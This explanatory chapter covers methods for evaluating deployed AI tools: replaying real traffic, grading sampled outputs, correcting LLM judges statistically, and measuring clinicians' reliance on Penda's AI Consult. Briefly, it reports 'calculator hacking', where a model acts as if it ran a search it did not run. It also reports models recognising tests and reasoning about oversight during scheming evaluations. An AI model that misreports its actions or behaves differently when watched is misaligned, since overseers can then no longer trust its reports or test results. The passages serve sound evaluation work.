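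The forecasts were fairly good. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. Williams and colleagues also compared replay with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that earlier models had handled badly. When a misbehaviour's rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next and the two methods could be compared, replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, against 54% for the usual tests.

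Replay did less well against the much simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. Replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall. The team also revised its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the release, though before looking at the results.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay set-up and the real product. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences. Evaluators who replay their own records should therefore use the same instructions, tools and settings as the live service.

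Replay is also unlikely to reveal rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

A bank or a clinic doesn't need OpenAI's traffic to use the method, because it can replay last month's cases before switching to a new model. Recent records from the actual service are worth having, because the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold when Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Replay can't replace a silent run, though, because the records are already complete. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) lists what only a live run can test, including whether the necessary data arrive reliably and whether delays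 make the system impractical.

### Models that recognise a test

Real inputs are also harder for a model to recognise as a test. This matters because if a model behaves better when it detects a test, its good results may not carry over to ordinary use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it to classify each as real use or a test. It labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations and 5.1% of those from replayed conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

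A model that can spot a test when asked may not behave differently in one. The reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote before answering is more direct evidence. In tests for scheming and for exploiting loopholes, 62% to 76% of runs contained reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or grading the model, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Automated monitors also judged that such reasoning influenced the model's decisions more often in those tests than in replayed conversations.

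A silent run avoids most of this problem because its inputs come from real work. Evaluators can reintroduce it by correcting spelling, naming someone "Test Patient" or adding an instruction that mentions an evaluation.

### Simulating tools and customers

To follow an agent beyond its first reply, evaluators have to simulate whatever it acts on. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 recorded coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using a language model to generate responses to the agent's commands. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated version of each session and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from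 guessing. But GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, so it may have missed flaws that a person would notice.

The digital bank Nubank simulates the customers as well. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes artificial customers who react to what the bank's support agent writes, while the agent's requests return made-up account data. A new version of the agent has to meet a preset criterion before the bank tries it on real customers.

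Nubank checked its simulation against real conversations, which matters because simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones in the Oxford study of medical chatbots. Simulated and real scores correlated strongly, but across only four versions of an earlier agent. The live tests are better evidence. The bank screened 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, then tried the chosen model on customers. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

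A live test of the winner can't show how many good candidates the simulation rejected. Nubank uses simulation to look for large differences and leaves small or ambiguous ones to live tests. That seems right, because a wrongly approved candidate still has to pass a test with real customers, whereas the bank loses the improvement that a wrongly rejected one would have brought.

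## Grading a sample of real outputs

A silent run or a live service can produce thousands of outputs a day. People who know the work have to judge whether the outputs are good, but they rarely have time to read them all, so they grade a sample. The result depends on which cases they read, the criteria in their grading guide and how consistently they apply those criteria.

### Drawing the sample

In a simple random sample, every output has the same chance of selection, so the share of bad outputs in the sample, *p*, estimates the share in the whole log. If *n* is the number of outputs graded, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If graders find problems in 18% of 400 outputs, the margin is about 3.8 percentage points. With the same rate in 100 outputs, it would be 7.5 points.

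A random sample may contain very few of the cases that worry the evaluator most. If newborns make up 1% of a clinic's patients, 400 random visits will include about four of them. The evaluator can instead draw a stratified sample, which takes a set number from each group, say 100 newborns and 300 other patients. The same approach works for outputs that users complained about. When combining the groups, the evaluator has to weight each group's result by its share of the log.

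Suppose users complained about 500 of 10,000 outputs. Graders read 200 of those and find problems in 80 (40%), then read 200 of the others and find problems in 10 (5%). Pooling the two samples gives an error rate of 22.5%, which is far too high. Weighting each group's rate by its share of all outputs gives 5% × 40% + 95% × 5%, or about 6.8%. That is roughly 675 bad outputs. Users complained about roughly 200 of them, so a team that reads only complaints would miss most of the problems.

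User ratings are a poor substitute for grading a sample. *Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Qian and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant for an Adobe data platform. Early customers gave no rating in 76% of interactions, and a single user supplied about 30% of the ratings. At Penda, clinicians rated one in eight of AI Consult's responses and gave a thumbs up to 94.5% of those. That is encouraging, but the clinicians who gave ratings may differ from those who didn't.

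The evaluator also has to decide what counts as one case. AI Consult calls the model several times per visit, so a random sample of calls would contain more long, complicated visits than a random sample of visits. Sampling calls makes sense for judging the alerts, but visits are a better unit for judging care.

### Writing the grading guide

A guide has to tell graders which mistakes matter. Adobe's team found errors in more than half of an early version's answers, yet users didn't seem to think it was that unreliable. The team concluded that some errors bother people much more than others, and sorted them by their effect on the user. The most serious errors are answers that look right but are wrong, because people may act on them. Visibly wrong answers are less serious if they leave the user stuck, and mildest if the user can fix them by rephrasing the question.

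Under this scheme, a change to the product can make an error less serious even if the model stays the same. When a filter rejected some legitimate questions, Adobe's team let users override it and get an answer, though the filter itself was no more accurate than before. Graders therefore need to see the output as the user saw it, with the buttons and warnings around it.

For their study of Penda's rollout, Korom and colleagues asked physicians to score four parts of each visit from 1 to 5: the history and examination, the investigations, the diagnosis and the treatment. A score of 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. Physicians also ticked specific faults, such as a diagnosis more precise than the evidence supported. Three investigators agreed on an example for every score. The team trained graders by video call, held regular sessions for questions, and told graders what resources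 the clinics had so that they wouldn't mark clinicians down for not ordering unavailable tests.

### Why graders change their criteria

Even a careful grading guide will probably need changes once people start using it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this problem "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine practitioners grade a language model's outputs with EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and picks automated checks that match the user's grades. In the standard task, the model had to extract the names of well-known people and things from tweets.

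Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but could only find out what their criteria were by grading. Some wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two participants first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to pass answers if most of the items were proper nouns. Several went back to change earlier grades. One participant twice failed an output they didn't think was bad, just to be consistent with previous grades.

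This was a small study of short sessions on a simple task, but the problem seems likely to be worse in complicated work. A guide for AI Consult might cover wrong diagnoses and doses, but graders might realise only after reading some outputs that it should also cover advice to prescribe drugs the clinic doesn't stock.

A registered protocol requires evaluators to fix their measures in advance, which criteria drift makes harder. A pilot can resolve most of this conflict. A participant in Shankar and colleagues' study suggested making everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. An evaluator could have graders read a few dozen outputs, argue about them and revise the guide. The evaluator would then register the final version and leave the pilot cases out of the results. If graders later find a serious gap in the guide, the evaluator should change it, have them regrade the earlier cases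 and report the results under both versions.

Graders should also read cases in random order. Suppose their standards tighten halfway through, so that the share of cases in which they find errors rises from 15% to 20%. If they read all the cases with the tool before those without it, the tool would appear to have cut errors by a quarter even if it had no effect. Repeating a few early cases near the end, without telling the graders, helps to reveal such a shift.

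Some revisions make the guide worse. Graders who see the same fault in every output may stop counting it as one, and the change from "all" to "most" proper nouns could be an example. Changes that relax a standard should therefore need approval from someone who can speak for the people it protects, such as a patient representative.

### Penda's first audit

Penda's quality team graded 100 randomly selected cases soon after clinicians began using the first version of AI Consult. For each case, the team saw the clinician's notes from before the request, the model's response and the final notes. They scored the response from 1 to 5, where 5 was outstanding, 3 was neutral and 1 was actively harmful, for instance because it encouraged an unnecessary test.

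| Grade | Responses |
|---|---|
| 5 | 64 |
| 4 | 21 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Not gradable, too little documentation | 1 |

The team judged no response unsafe, but 99 cases are too few to show that unsafe responses are rare. If 3% of all responses were unsafe, the chance of finding none in 99 would be 0.97⁹⁹, or about 5%. The team can therefore rule out only rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. When a sample contains no unsafe responses, dividing 3 by the sample size approximates this upper limit.

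A 3% rate would be a serious problem at Penda. With 1,000 visits a day and clinicians using the tool in 60% of them, about 18 responses a day would be harmful. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, the team would have needed about 3,000 gradable responses with no harmful ones among them. Reading those at five minutes each would take 250 hours.

The calculation also assumes that the graders would have recognised a harmful response. They worked for the organisation that built the tool, and one misjudged case could have changed the main result. The audit also covered only responses that clinicians had requested, whereas version 2 comments on every visit and has a different design. The results were a reasonable basis for a closely watched pilot, which is how Penda used them, but they provide little evidence of how often version 2 gives harmful advice.

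### The blinded panel

For the later rollout, Korom and colleagues compared whole visits with and without the tool. They had 108 physicians from around the world, 29 of them from Kenya, grade a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians didn't know which visits involved AI Consult, or even that the study was about an AI tool. Graders who knew might have looked harder for the AI's mistakes or been more willing to excuse them. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the panel of clinicians in the later randomised trial also didn't know whether AI had been used.

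Cases may still show signs of the tool after its name is removed. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, with a median of about 600 characters by the end of the study, against 490 for clinicians without it. Physician graders might give a fuller note a better score even if the patient received the same care. An evaluator can check the blinding by asking graders to guess which cases used the tool. If the groups are the same size and the blinding worked, graders should be right about half the time.

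Reviewers who grade records also can't see what the clinician missed or chose not to write down. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026) points out this limit and describes an alternative from two outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria, where physicians independently assessed the same patients without knowing about the AI's involvement, and the researchers also used objective test results. This costs much more per case because a physician has to be there while the patient is. A team could use it for a small subsample to find out how much the records leave out.

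### How far the physicians agreed

Two physicians independently graded 1,387 of Penda's visits, about a quarter of the sample. Their scores were within one point of each other in 78% of cases for the history and in 66% to 69% for the other parts of the visit. Two people choosing at random from five scores would be that close 52% of the time, so the agreement is weaker than it sounds.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so it is 0 at chance level and 1 at complete agreement. Kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29 for whether a visit contained an error. The physicians found treatment errors in roughly half of visits, so chance agreement was about 50%, and a kappa of 0.22 means that two physicians agreed about 61% of the time. That is weak agreement for a panel with this much training, and it makes the verdict on any single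 visit unreliable.

A comparison between groups can still show which is better when graders disagree a lot, if their mistakes affect both groups equally. Suppose errors occur in 50% of visits without a tool and 40% with it, and graders catch 80% of the errors but also wrongly report errors in 20% of the error-free visits. They will report rates of 50% and 44%, so the difference shrinks from 10 points to 6 but still favours the tool. Mistakes that affect one group more, such as giving extra credit for longer notes, are more dangerous because they can create a difference where none exists.

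The physicians' grades also provide a check on Penda's "left in red" rate, which relies on the model's own ratings of the notes. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the model's final rating for treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. The colours therefore track treatment errors, although physicians still found one in about a third of the visits rated green. For investigations, the error rate was around 30% whatever the colour, so Penda would learn little about the quality of investigations by counting red alerts.

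### Language models as judges

Korom and colleagues also gave the physicians' form to two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, which could grade every visit. The table shows agreement (kappa) on whether a visit contained an error.

| Part of the visit | Two physicians | GPT-4.1 and a physician | o3 and a physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Investigations | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
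| Diagnosis | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Treatment | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

The models' grades mostly matched physicians' grades at least as closely as physicians' grades matched each other, but they generally showed a larger benefit from AI Consult. Clinicians with the tool made 13% fewer treatment errors by the physicians' grades, 22% fewer by GPT-4.1's and 19% fewer by o3's.

Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be an effect of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable when people aim for it. AI Consult is a language model that checks notes, so clinicians may have learned to write notes that language models rate highly. The judges may also have given longer notes more credit. A more favourable explanation is that the models graded more consistently than the physicians, so grading errors hid less of the true difference. The physicians' figure is too low if that explanation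 is right, and the judges' figure is too high if either of the others is. The agreement figures can't settle this because they don't show whether the judges treated the two groups differently.

Other evidence on LLM judges is also mixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. In the 13 whose agreement rates it compared, judges and experts agreed 66% to 96% of the time (median 83%). Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies, much higher than at Penda. Judges tended to do better on narrow questions with explicit criteria, such as whether the record supports a statement, than on open-ended ones, such as the quality of counselling.

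These agreement figures depend heavily on the comparison. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. In another, 80% raw agreement corresponded to a kappa of 0.59, because one grade was much more common than the others. Evaluators therefore need kappa and the number of experts to interpret an agreement percentage.

Model judges also have some predictable biases. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists preferences for longer answers, answers in a particular position, the judge's own outputs and answers with citations, even invented ones. Human graders have biases too, including a tendency to favor answers that seem authoritative. Li and colleagues add that a judge from the same family as the model it grades may share its blind spots. It helps somewhat to use a different company's model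 as the judge, shuffle the order of answers and hide which system wrote each one.

The examples in a judge's instructions can also distort its grades. According to *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), examples that are mostly acceptances make a judge too generous, but examples that are mostly rejections didn't make it too harsh. The evidence for that asymmetry comes from only one set of mostly rejected examples per dataset. Either way, the distortion is easy to reduce by balancing the examples and averaging the results over at least four different selections of them.

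Changing the judge can change the result a great deal. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested an instruction that tells medical chatbots to list missing evidence and withhold a diagnosis when there is too little evidence. Four models each answered 300 benchmark cases with and without the instruction. It reduced the rate of unsafe, overconfident answers by 24.7 percentage points when GPT-5.4-nano was the judge, but by 13.1 points when Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers. Agreement between the two judges had a kappa of 0.19, and GPT-5.4-nano was the stricter one in almost every disagreement.

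Physicians who didn't know the judges' verdicts agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 in all 46 disputed cases they could assess. In a separate set of 66 answers, GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six that most of the physicians considered unsafe, but it also flagged 45% of the safe ones. Both judges correctly found that the instruction helped, but the first judge's figure overstated the benefit by a factor of nearly two.

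The physicians' grades also needed checking. One of the three physicians called 88% of answers unsafe in one set after calling 6% unsafe in another, and gave nearly identical reasons for 79 of 90 answers. Afrasyab excluded that set of grades. Evaluators should look at each grader's results separately, because an average can hide a grader who has stopped reading the answers.

### Correcting a judge with expert grades

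A language model judge's raw scores can mislead even when they agree well with human ratings. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows this with 860 real student essays on four topics. Trained human raters had found no significant difference in quality between the topics. A panel of six language models agreed well with them, with a weighted kappa of 0.66 (a measure that penalises large disagreements more). Yet the panel's scores differed significantly between topics, because it slightly overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another. Scoring more essays with the same judges would have made this false difference look more certain.

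Prediction-powered inference solves this by using a small set of expert grades to measure the judge's bias and subtract it. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies the method to a live product test. It recommends accepting that judges are biased and correcting for the bias statistically, whereas most earlier work tried to build better judges.

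For the simple case where each output is either acceptable or not, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula that amounts to this:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all outputs − (judge's rate on the expert sample − experts' rate on the expert sample)

Suppose a judge flags 12% of 10,000 outputs. Experts grade a random 400 of them and flag 72 (18%). The judge flagged 52 of the same 400 (13%), including 44 of the experts' 72. The judge's rate on the sample is 5 points too low, so the evaluator adds 5 points to its rate on all 10,000 outputs, which gives a corrected rate of 17%.

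The margin of error has two sources, the limited number of outputs the judge graded and the limited number the experts graded:

margin = 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (*d* − *b*²)/*m* )

Here *p* is the judge's rate on the *n* outputs, *d* is the share of the *m* expert-graded outputs on which the judge and the experts disagree, and *b* is the difference between their rates. The judge flagged 8 outputs that the experts passed and passed 28 that they flagged, so *d* is 36/400, or 9%. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/10,000 + (0.09 − 0.05²)/400), or about 3 points. (The formula assumes that the two sets of outputs are separate, but an overlap of 400 in 10,000 makes almost no difference.)

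| Method | Estimated rate of bad outputs | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 outputs | 12% | ±0.6 points |
| Experts alone, 400 outputs | 18% | ±3.8 points |
| Both combined | 17% | ±3.0 points |

The judge alone gives the most precise estimate, but that estimate is wrong. The judge agrees with the experts on 91% of the 400 outputs but misses 28 of the 72 bad ones. Adding its grades to the experts' helps modestly. Experts alone would have to grade about 640 outputs to get a margin of 3 points, so with the judge they can grade about 240 fewer outputs.

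A judge saves more expert grading when its grades follow the experts' more closely. Arawjo estimates that the combined grades are worth *m*/(1 − *ρ*²(1 − *m*/*N*)) expert grades, where *N* is the total number of outputs and *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts'. In the example, *ρ*² is about 0.45 and the formula gives about 700. This is slightly higher than 640 because the formula assumes a refined version of the method that gives an unreliable judge less weight. Arawjo recommends a *ρ*² of at least 0.4 and advises dropping the judge if *ρ*² is below 0.2.

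The correction works only if the evaluator chooses the expert-graded outputs at random. If the experts in the example had read only what the judge flagged, they would have confirmed about 85% of the flags and might have put the true rate at 10%, because they would never have seen the bad outputs that the judge passed. The evaluator also has to develop the judge's instructions on other cases, such as the pilot cases used for the grading guide, because a judge tuned on the 400 would look more accurate there than it is elsewhere. Arawjo suggests at least 30 expert grades for each group in a comparison.

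When comparing work with and without a tool, the evaluator needs to correct the judge's scores separately for each group. Arawjo constructs an example in which a new instruction makes an AI's written feedback shorter and better, but the judge's scores show no improvement because it rates long texts higher. With only 15 human grades for each version, the corrected estimate shows an improvement of 1.4 points on a 25-point scale. At Penda, the group with the tool had longer notes, so a judge that favored length would have exaggerated the benefit. Physicians had graded random visits from both groups, which separate correction requires.

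Prediction-powered inference treats the experts' verdicts as the truth. If experts favor long notes, the corrected result will have the same bias, and if their disagreements make a real difference look smaller, the corrected result will understate it too. Evaluators who can afford more expert time may sometimes do better to have two experts grade each case and discuss their disagreements than to have one expert grade twice as many cases.

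The method also helps little with rare harms. If experts find no harmful output among 400, the true rate could still be about 0.75%, and the evaluator can't tell how many harmful outputs the judge misses. A strict judge can at least narrow the search. Suppose 5 in 1,000 outputs are harmful and a judge catches all of them but also flags 45% of the safe ones, as GPT-5.4-nano did in Afrasyab's study. Experts would read about 450 outputs to find the five. They should still read a random sample of the other 550, because Afrasyab's evidence that the judge misses nothing comes from only six unsafe answers.

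## Observing what people do with the outputs

Expert grades show how good a tool's outputs are, but those outputs help or harm only if people read and act on them. Once people can see the outputs, evaluators can study what they do with them. The easiest place to start is the log the software already keeps. A log can show that a clinician left an alert unresolved, but usually not why, so evaluators also have to watch people work and talk to them.

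### Five measures from the logs

| Measure | Definition | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Outputs people used, divided by outputs they received | Whether people find a use for the tool | People may accept an output without reading it |
| Amount of editing | Share of the output that people changed before using it | How far the output was from what they wanted | A heavily edited draft may still have saved time |
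| Override rate | Recommendations people rejected, divided by those they received | Where people and the tool disagree | The person may be right |
| Time to decision | Time between seeing the output and acting on it | Whether the tool speeds up or slows down the work | Careful reading looks the same as waiting for a slow computer |
| Later reversal | Share of accepted outputs that someone later changed or undid | Problems that nobody noticed at first | People also change good work when their needs change |

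Such signals are easier to interpret in an online shop, where adding an item to the basket is close to the customer's goal. Maharaj and colleagues point out that users of an AI assistant have many different goals and often reach them much later.

Coding provides some of the best data on acceptance. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with AI agents that can edit files and run commands. The programmers had installed software that records each session and links it, line by line, to the code they saved to the project (a "commit"). About 59% of the code the agents wrote ended up in a commit. Excluding code that the agents themselves replaced along the way raises the figure to 65%, so two teams could report different acceptance rates from the same log.

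Baumann and colleagues caution that users may keep more of an agent's code either because it fits their needs better or because they check it less. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which the researchers call "vibe coding", users kept 65% of what it wrote, compared with 56% when people and agents shared the writing. But an automated scanner found about 3.8 times as many new security problems per line in vibe-coded work as in code that people wrote themselves, and 3.2 times as many as in shared work. These security results make less checking a plausible explanation, although the projects may also have differed.

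Rejections are just as hard to interpret. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. But the most common type of user was an "expert nitpicker", who had a stable goal and kept correcting the details. Such a user may push back many times and still be glad of the help.

To measure editing, researchers often compare the words in a draft with the words in the final text. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025) did this in a hospital where staff don't work in English. Clinicians used the AI's draft as a starting point for 58% of messages. Among those who kept more than a tenth of the draft, 86% of its words reached the patient. These clinicians spent less time writing but longer reading before they acted, so their total time in the inbox was about the same, which an evaluator who timed only the writing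 would have missed.

The 86% figure excludes drafts that clinicians mostly discarded, so it doesn't describe the average draft. Counting words also ignores their importance. If a draft tells a patient to "stop taking the tablets before the operation" and the clinician changes "stop" to "keep", six of the seven words (86%) survive, but the instruction is reversed.

Results from one hospital may not carry over to another. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found low use of AI drafts in live pilots, and clinicians nearly always had to edit them. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. Heavy editing can still save time. For example, someone who needs ten minutes to write a letter from scratch might rewrite half of a draft in six.

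Time to decision is also hard to interpret. In Penda's rollout, the median visit took 16.4 minutes for clinicians with AI Consult and 13.0 for those without it. The difference grew with the number of times the model checked the record, which Korom and colleagues interpret as clinicians using the time to deal with alerts. But in the later randomised trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Neither result separates time spent thinking about the patient from time spent typing a longer note or waiting for a response.

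### Whether accepted work lasts

Checking whether people later reverse their decision to accept an output can reveal mistakes they missed at first. This method suits programming particularly well, because version-control software keeps a history of every line. But studies disagree about how long code written by AI agents lasts. Some found that it outlasts human code, some that it lasts about as long, and others that people modify it sooner.

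Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much the choice of method affects comparisons between the survival of agent and human code. They followed 854,139 lines that agents and people had added to 215 open-source projects, and analysed them in 88 ways. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. The choice of method changed the size of this difference but almost never its direction.

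Whether people appeared to modify code from Devin, an autonomous agent, sooner depended on the method of analysis. When the researchers compared code across projects and treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed earlier modification. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only 3 did, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. If a developer replaces a 2,000-line module, counting each line separately records 2,000 reversals for a single decision.

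A modification isn't necessarily a correction. To find out why people had changed the code, Rahman and colleagues sorted the changes with keyword rules and with three language models. Only with the keyword rules did they find signs that people changed Devin's code for different reasons than human-written code, and those rules agreed poorly with human labels (a kappa of 0.38, against 0.69 to 0.72 for the models). Evaluators should therefore read a sample of reversals before calling them errors. They should also remember that unused code can survive for years.

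### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

None of the five measures accounts for whether the output was right. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. To measure it, evaluators need an expert verdict on each output as well as a record of what the person did.

| | Followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** | Appropriate reliance (*a*) | Under-reliance (*b*) |
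| **Advice wrong** | Over-reliance (*c*) | Appropriate override (*d*) |

The under-reliance rate is *b*/(*a* + *b*), the share of correct advice that people did not follow. The over-reliance rate is *c*/(*c* + *d*), the share of incorrect advice that people followed.

Evaluators should report separately how often people follow a tool's right answers and how often they follow its wrong ones, because a careless reviewer can get a higher combined score than a careful one. Suppose a tool is right in 90 cases out of 100. A reviewer who follows every answer responds appropriately 90 times but lets through ten errors. A colleague who follows 80 of the 90 right answers and rejects 8 of the 10 wrong ones responds appropriately only 88 times, but lets through two errors.

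Findings from Penda depend heavily on how "followed" is defined. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024 in which clinicians had asked version 1 of AI Consult for detailed feedback. The reviewers could compare the notes from before and after each request.

| | Followed at least partly | Not followed | Share followed |
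|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful advice about a risky plan | 118 | 362 | 25% |
| Harmful advice | 67 | 48 | 58% |

(The paper gives 22% for helpful advice, apparently because it also counts some risky plans for which the tool gave no useful guidance.) By these figures, the under-reliance rate was 75% and the over-reliance rate was 58%. Clinicians seem to have been more than twice as likely to follow harmful advice as helpful.

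The comparison is probably unfair. When the researchers looked again at the 37 cases with major safety concerns, they found that many were matters of judgement. In most, the tool had failed to object to something, for instance by endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who then changed nothing could count as having adopted harmful advice, whereas helpful advice about a risky plan counted as followed only if the clinician changed the plan. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits.

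Suppose that 30 of the 67 harmful outputs that clinicians "followed" only confirmed what they had already decided. Without those, the over-reliance rate would be 37 out of 85, or 44%. Those 30 outputs still matter, because they may have stopped a clinician from reconsidering. But a tool that fails to catch clinicians' mistakes needs a different remedy from one that leads clinicians to make them.

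Recording a person's decision before and after they see the model's advice lets evaluators separate advice that changed the decision from advice that only confirmed it. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, Nigerian health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, received a language model's feedback and could then revise the plan. They changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients. However, writing a first plan adds a step that ordinary users might skip, and some people may defend a plan once they have written it down.

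### A thousand red alerts

The randomised trial of version 2 found no significant difference in treatment failure. It also examined how clinicians responded to red alerts, the tool's most serious warnings. Agweyu and colleagues had a panel of Kenyan family physicians review 1,000 of these alerts. The panel judged the advice, whether the clinician followed it, and whether the response was clinically justified.

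The panel rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the advice fully and 57.3% partly, and did not follow the other 23.2%. The following breakdown comes from the counts in the paper's diagram of these decisions.

| Panel's view of the advice | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
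| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| Total | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |

Clinicians showed some ability to tell safe advice from unsafe. They rejected 40% of the unsafe advice outright, compared with 22% of the safe advice, but fully followed about a fifth of each.

The rates depend heavily on whether evaluators count partly following advice (the middle column) as following it. If they do, the under-reliance rate is 22% and the over-reliance rate is 60%. If they count only full adherence, under-reliance rises to 80% and over-reliance falls to 21%. The over-reliance figures are also imprecise because they come from only 42 alerts. The margin of error for the 60% figure is about 15 percentage points either way.

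The panel considered only 28.4% of the clinicians' responses justified. Most of the criticism concerned advice that clinicians had followed in part:

| Clinician's response | Cases | Judged justified |
|---|---|---|
| Fully followed the advice | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Partly followed it | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

These results are good evidence that the red alerts usually contained sensible advice and that clinicians often left some of it undone, but weaker evidence that the clinicians made bad decisions. Following advice "partly" could mean changing a dangerous prescription but not adding a recommended note about diet, or the reverse. The panel also worked from records, which may not show that a patient refused a test or couldn't pay for it.

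The sample contained only cases with a red alert, where the model had found something seriously wrong, so the figures don't mean that clinicians treated 71.6% of all their patients badly. The sample also can't show how clinicians responded to yellow alerts or how many problems the model missed.

Penda added no incentives or enforcement during the trial, so the figures come from clinicians who were free to ignore the tool. That freedom was sometimes useful, because if clinicians had obeyed every alert, they would have followed all 42 pieces of unsafe advice.

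### Penda's "left in red" rate

During the earlier rollout, Penda needed a measure it could track from week to week without a panel of physicians. It chose the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in at least one category, such as diagnosis or treatment, was still red. A visit with one unresolved problem therefore counts the same as a visit with four.

The alerts made little difference at first. In the group with the tool, 35% to 40% of visits ended this way, about the same as in the comparison group, where the alerts were hidden.

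A high rate may mean that clinicians don't see the alerts, don't read them, or read them and disagree. Each cause needs a different response, so Penda's managers had to find out which ones applied before they could bring the rate down.

They combined technical fixes with persuasion. At training sessions, clinical leaders presented real cases in which a colleague had acted on a red alert and improved a patient's care. Each clinic had a respected clinician who coached the others weekly. Many clinicians were surprised by their own scores and ranks. Managers recognised those who used the tool well.

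The rate then fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the hidden comparison group. An easier mix of patients is therefore unlikely to have caused the fall. The comparison can't show how much coaching contributed, because Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted its instructions.

The alerts seem to have worked in two ways. By the end, about 35% of visits in the group with the tool started red and 20% finished red, so clinicians cleared roughly 15 per 100 visits. In the comparison group, 45% to 50% started red and 40% finished red, a drop of only 5 to 10. Clinicians who saw the alerts therefore triggered fewer of them and also resolved more of those they did trigger. (This is approximate, because a record can also turn red partway through a visit.)

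Among clinicians with the highest rates, the improvement partly reversed towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had generally disengaged. An average across all clinicians would have hidden this group, and talking with them would probably have helped more than ranking them again.

The larger danger is that people learn to clear the alert instead of fixing the problem. If AI Consult flags a missing blood pressure reading, a clinician can take the patient's blood pressure or type in a plausible number, and either may turn the alert green. Personal scores make it more tempting to type in a number, especially late in a long shift.

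The measure also penalises clinicians who are right to override a red alert. One clinician complained in Penda's survey that the tool rated injections red even after the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. By the end of the rollout, the best-scoring tenth of clinicians had a left-in-red rate of zero. That is a questionable target, because the trial's panel judged 4.2% of red-alert advice unsafe or inappropriate.

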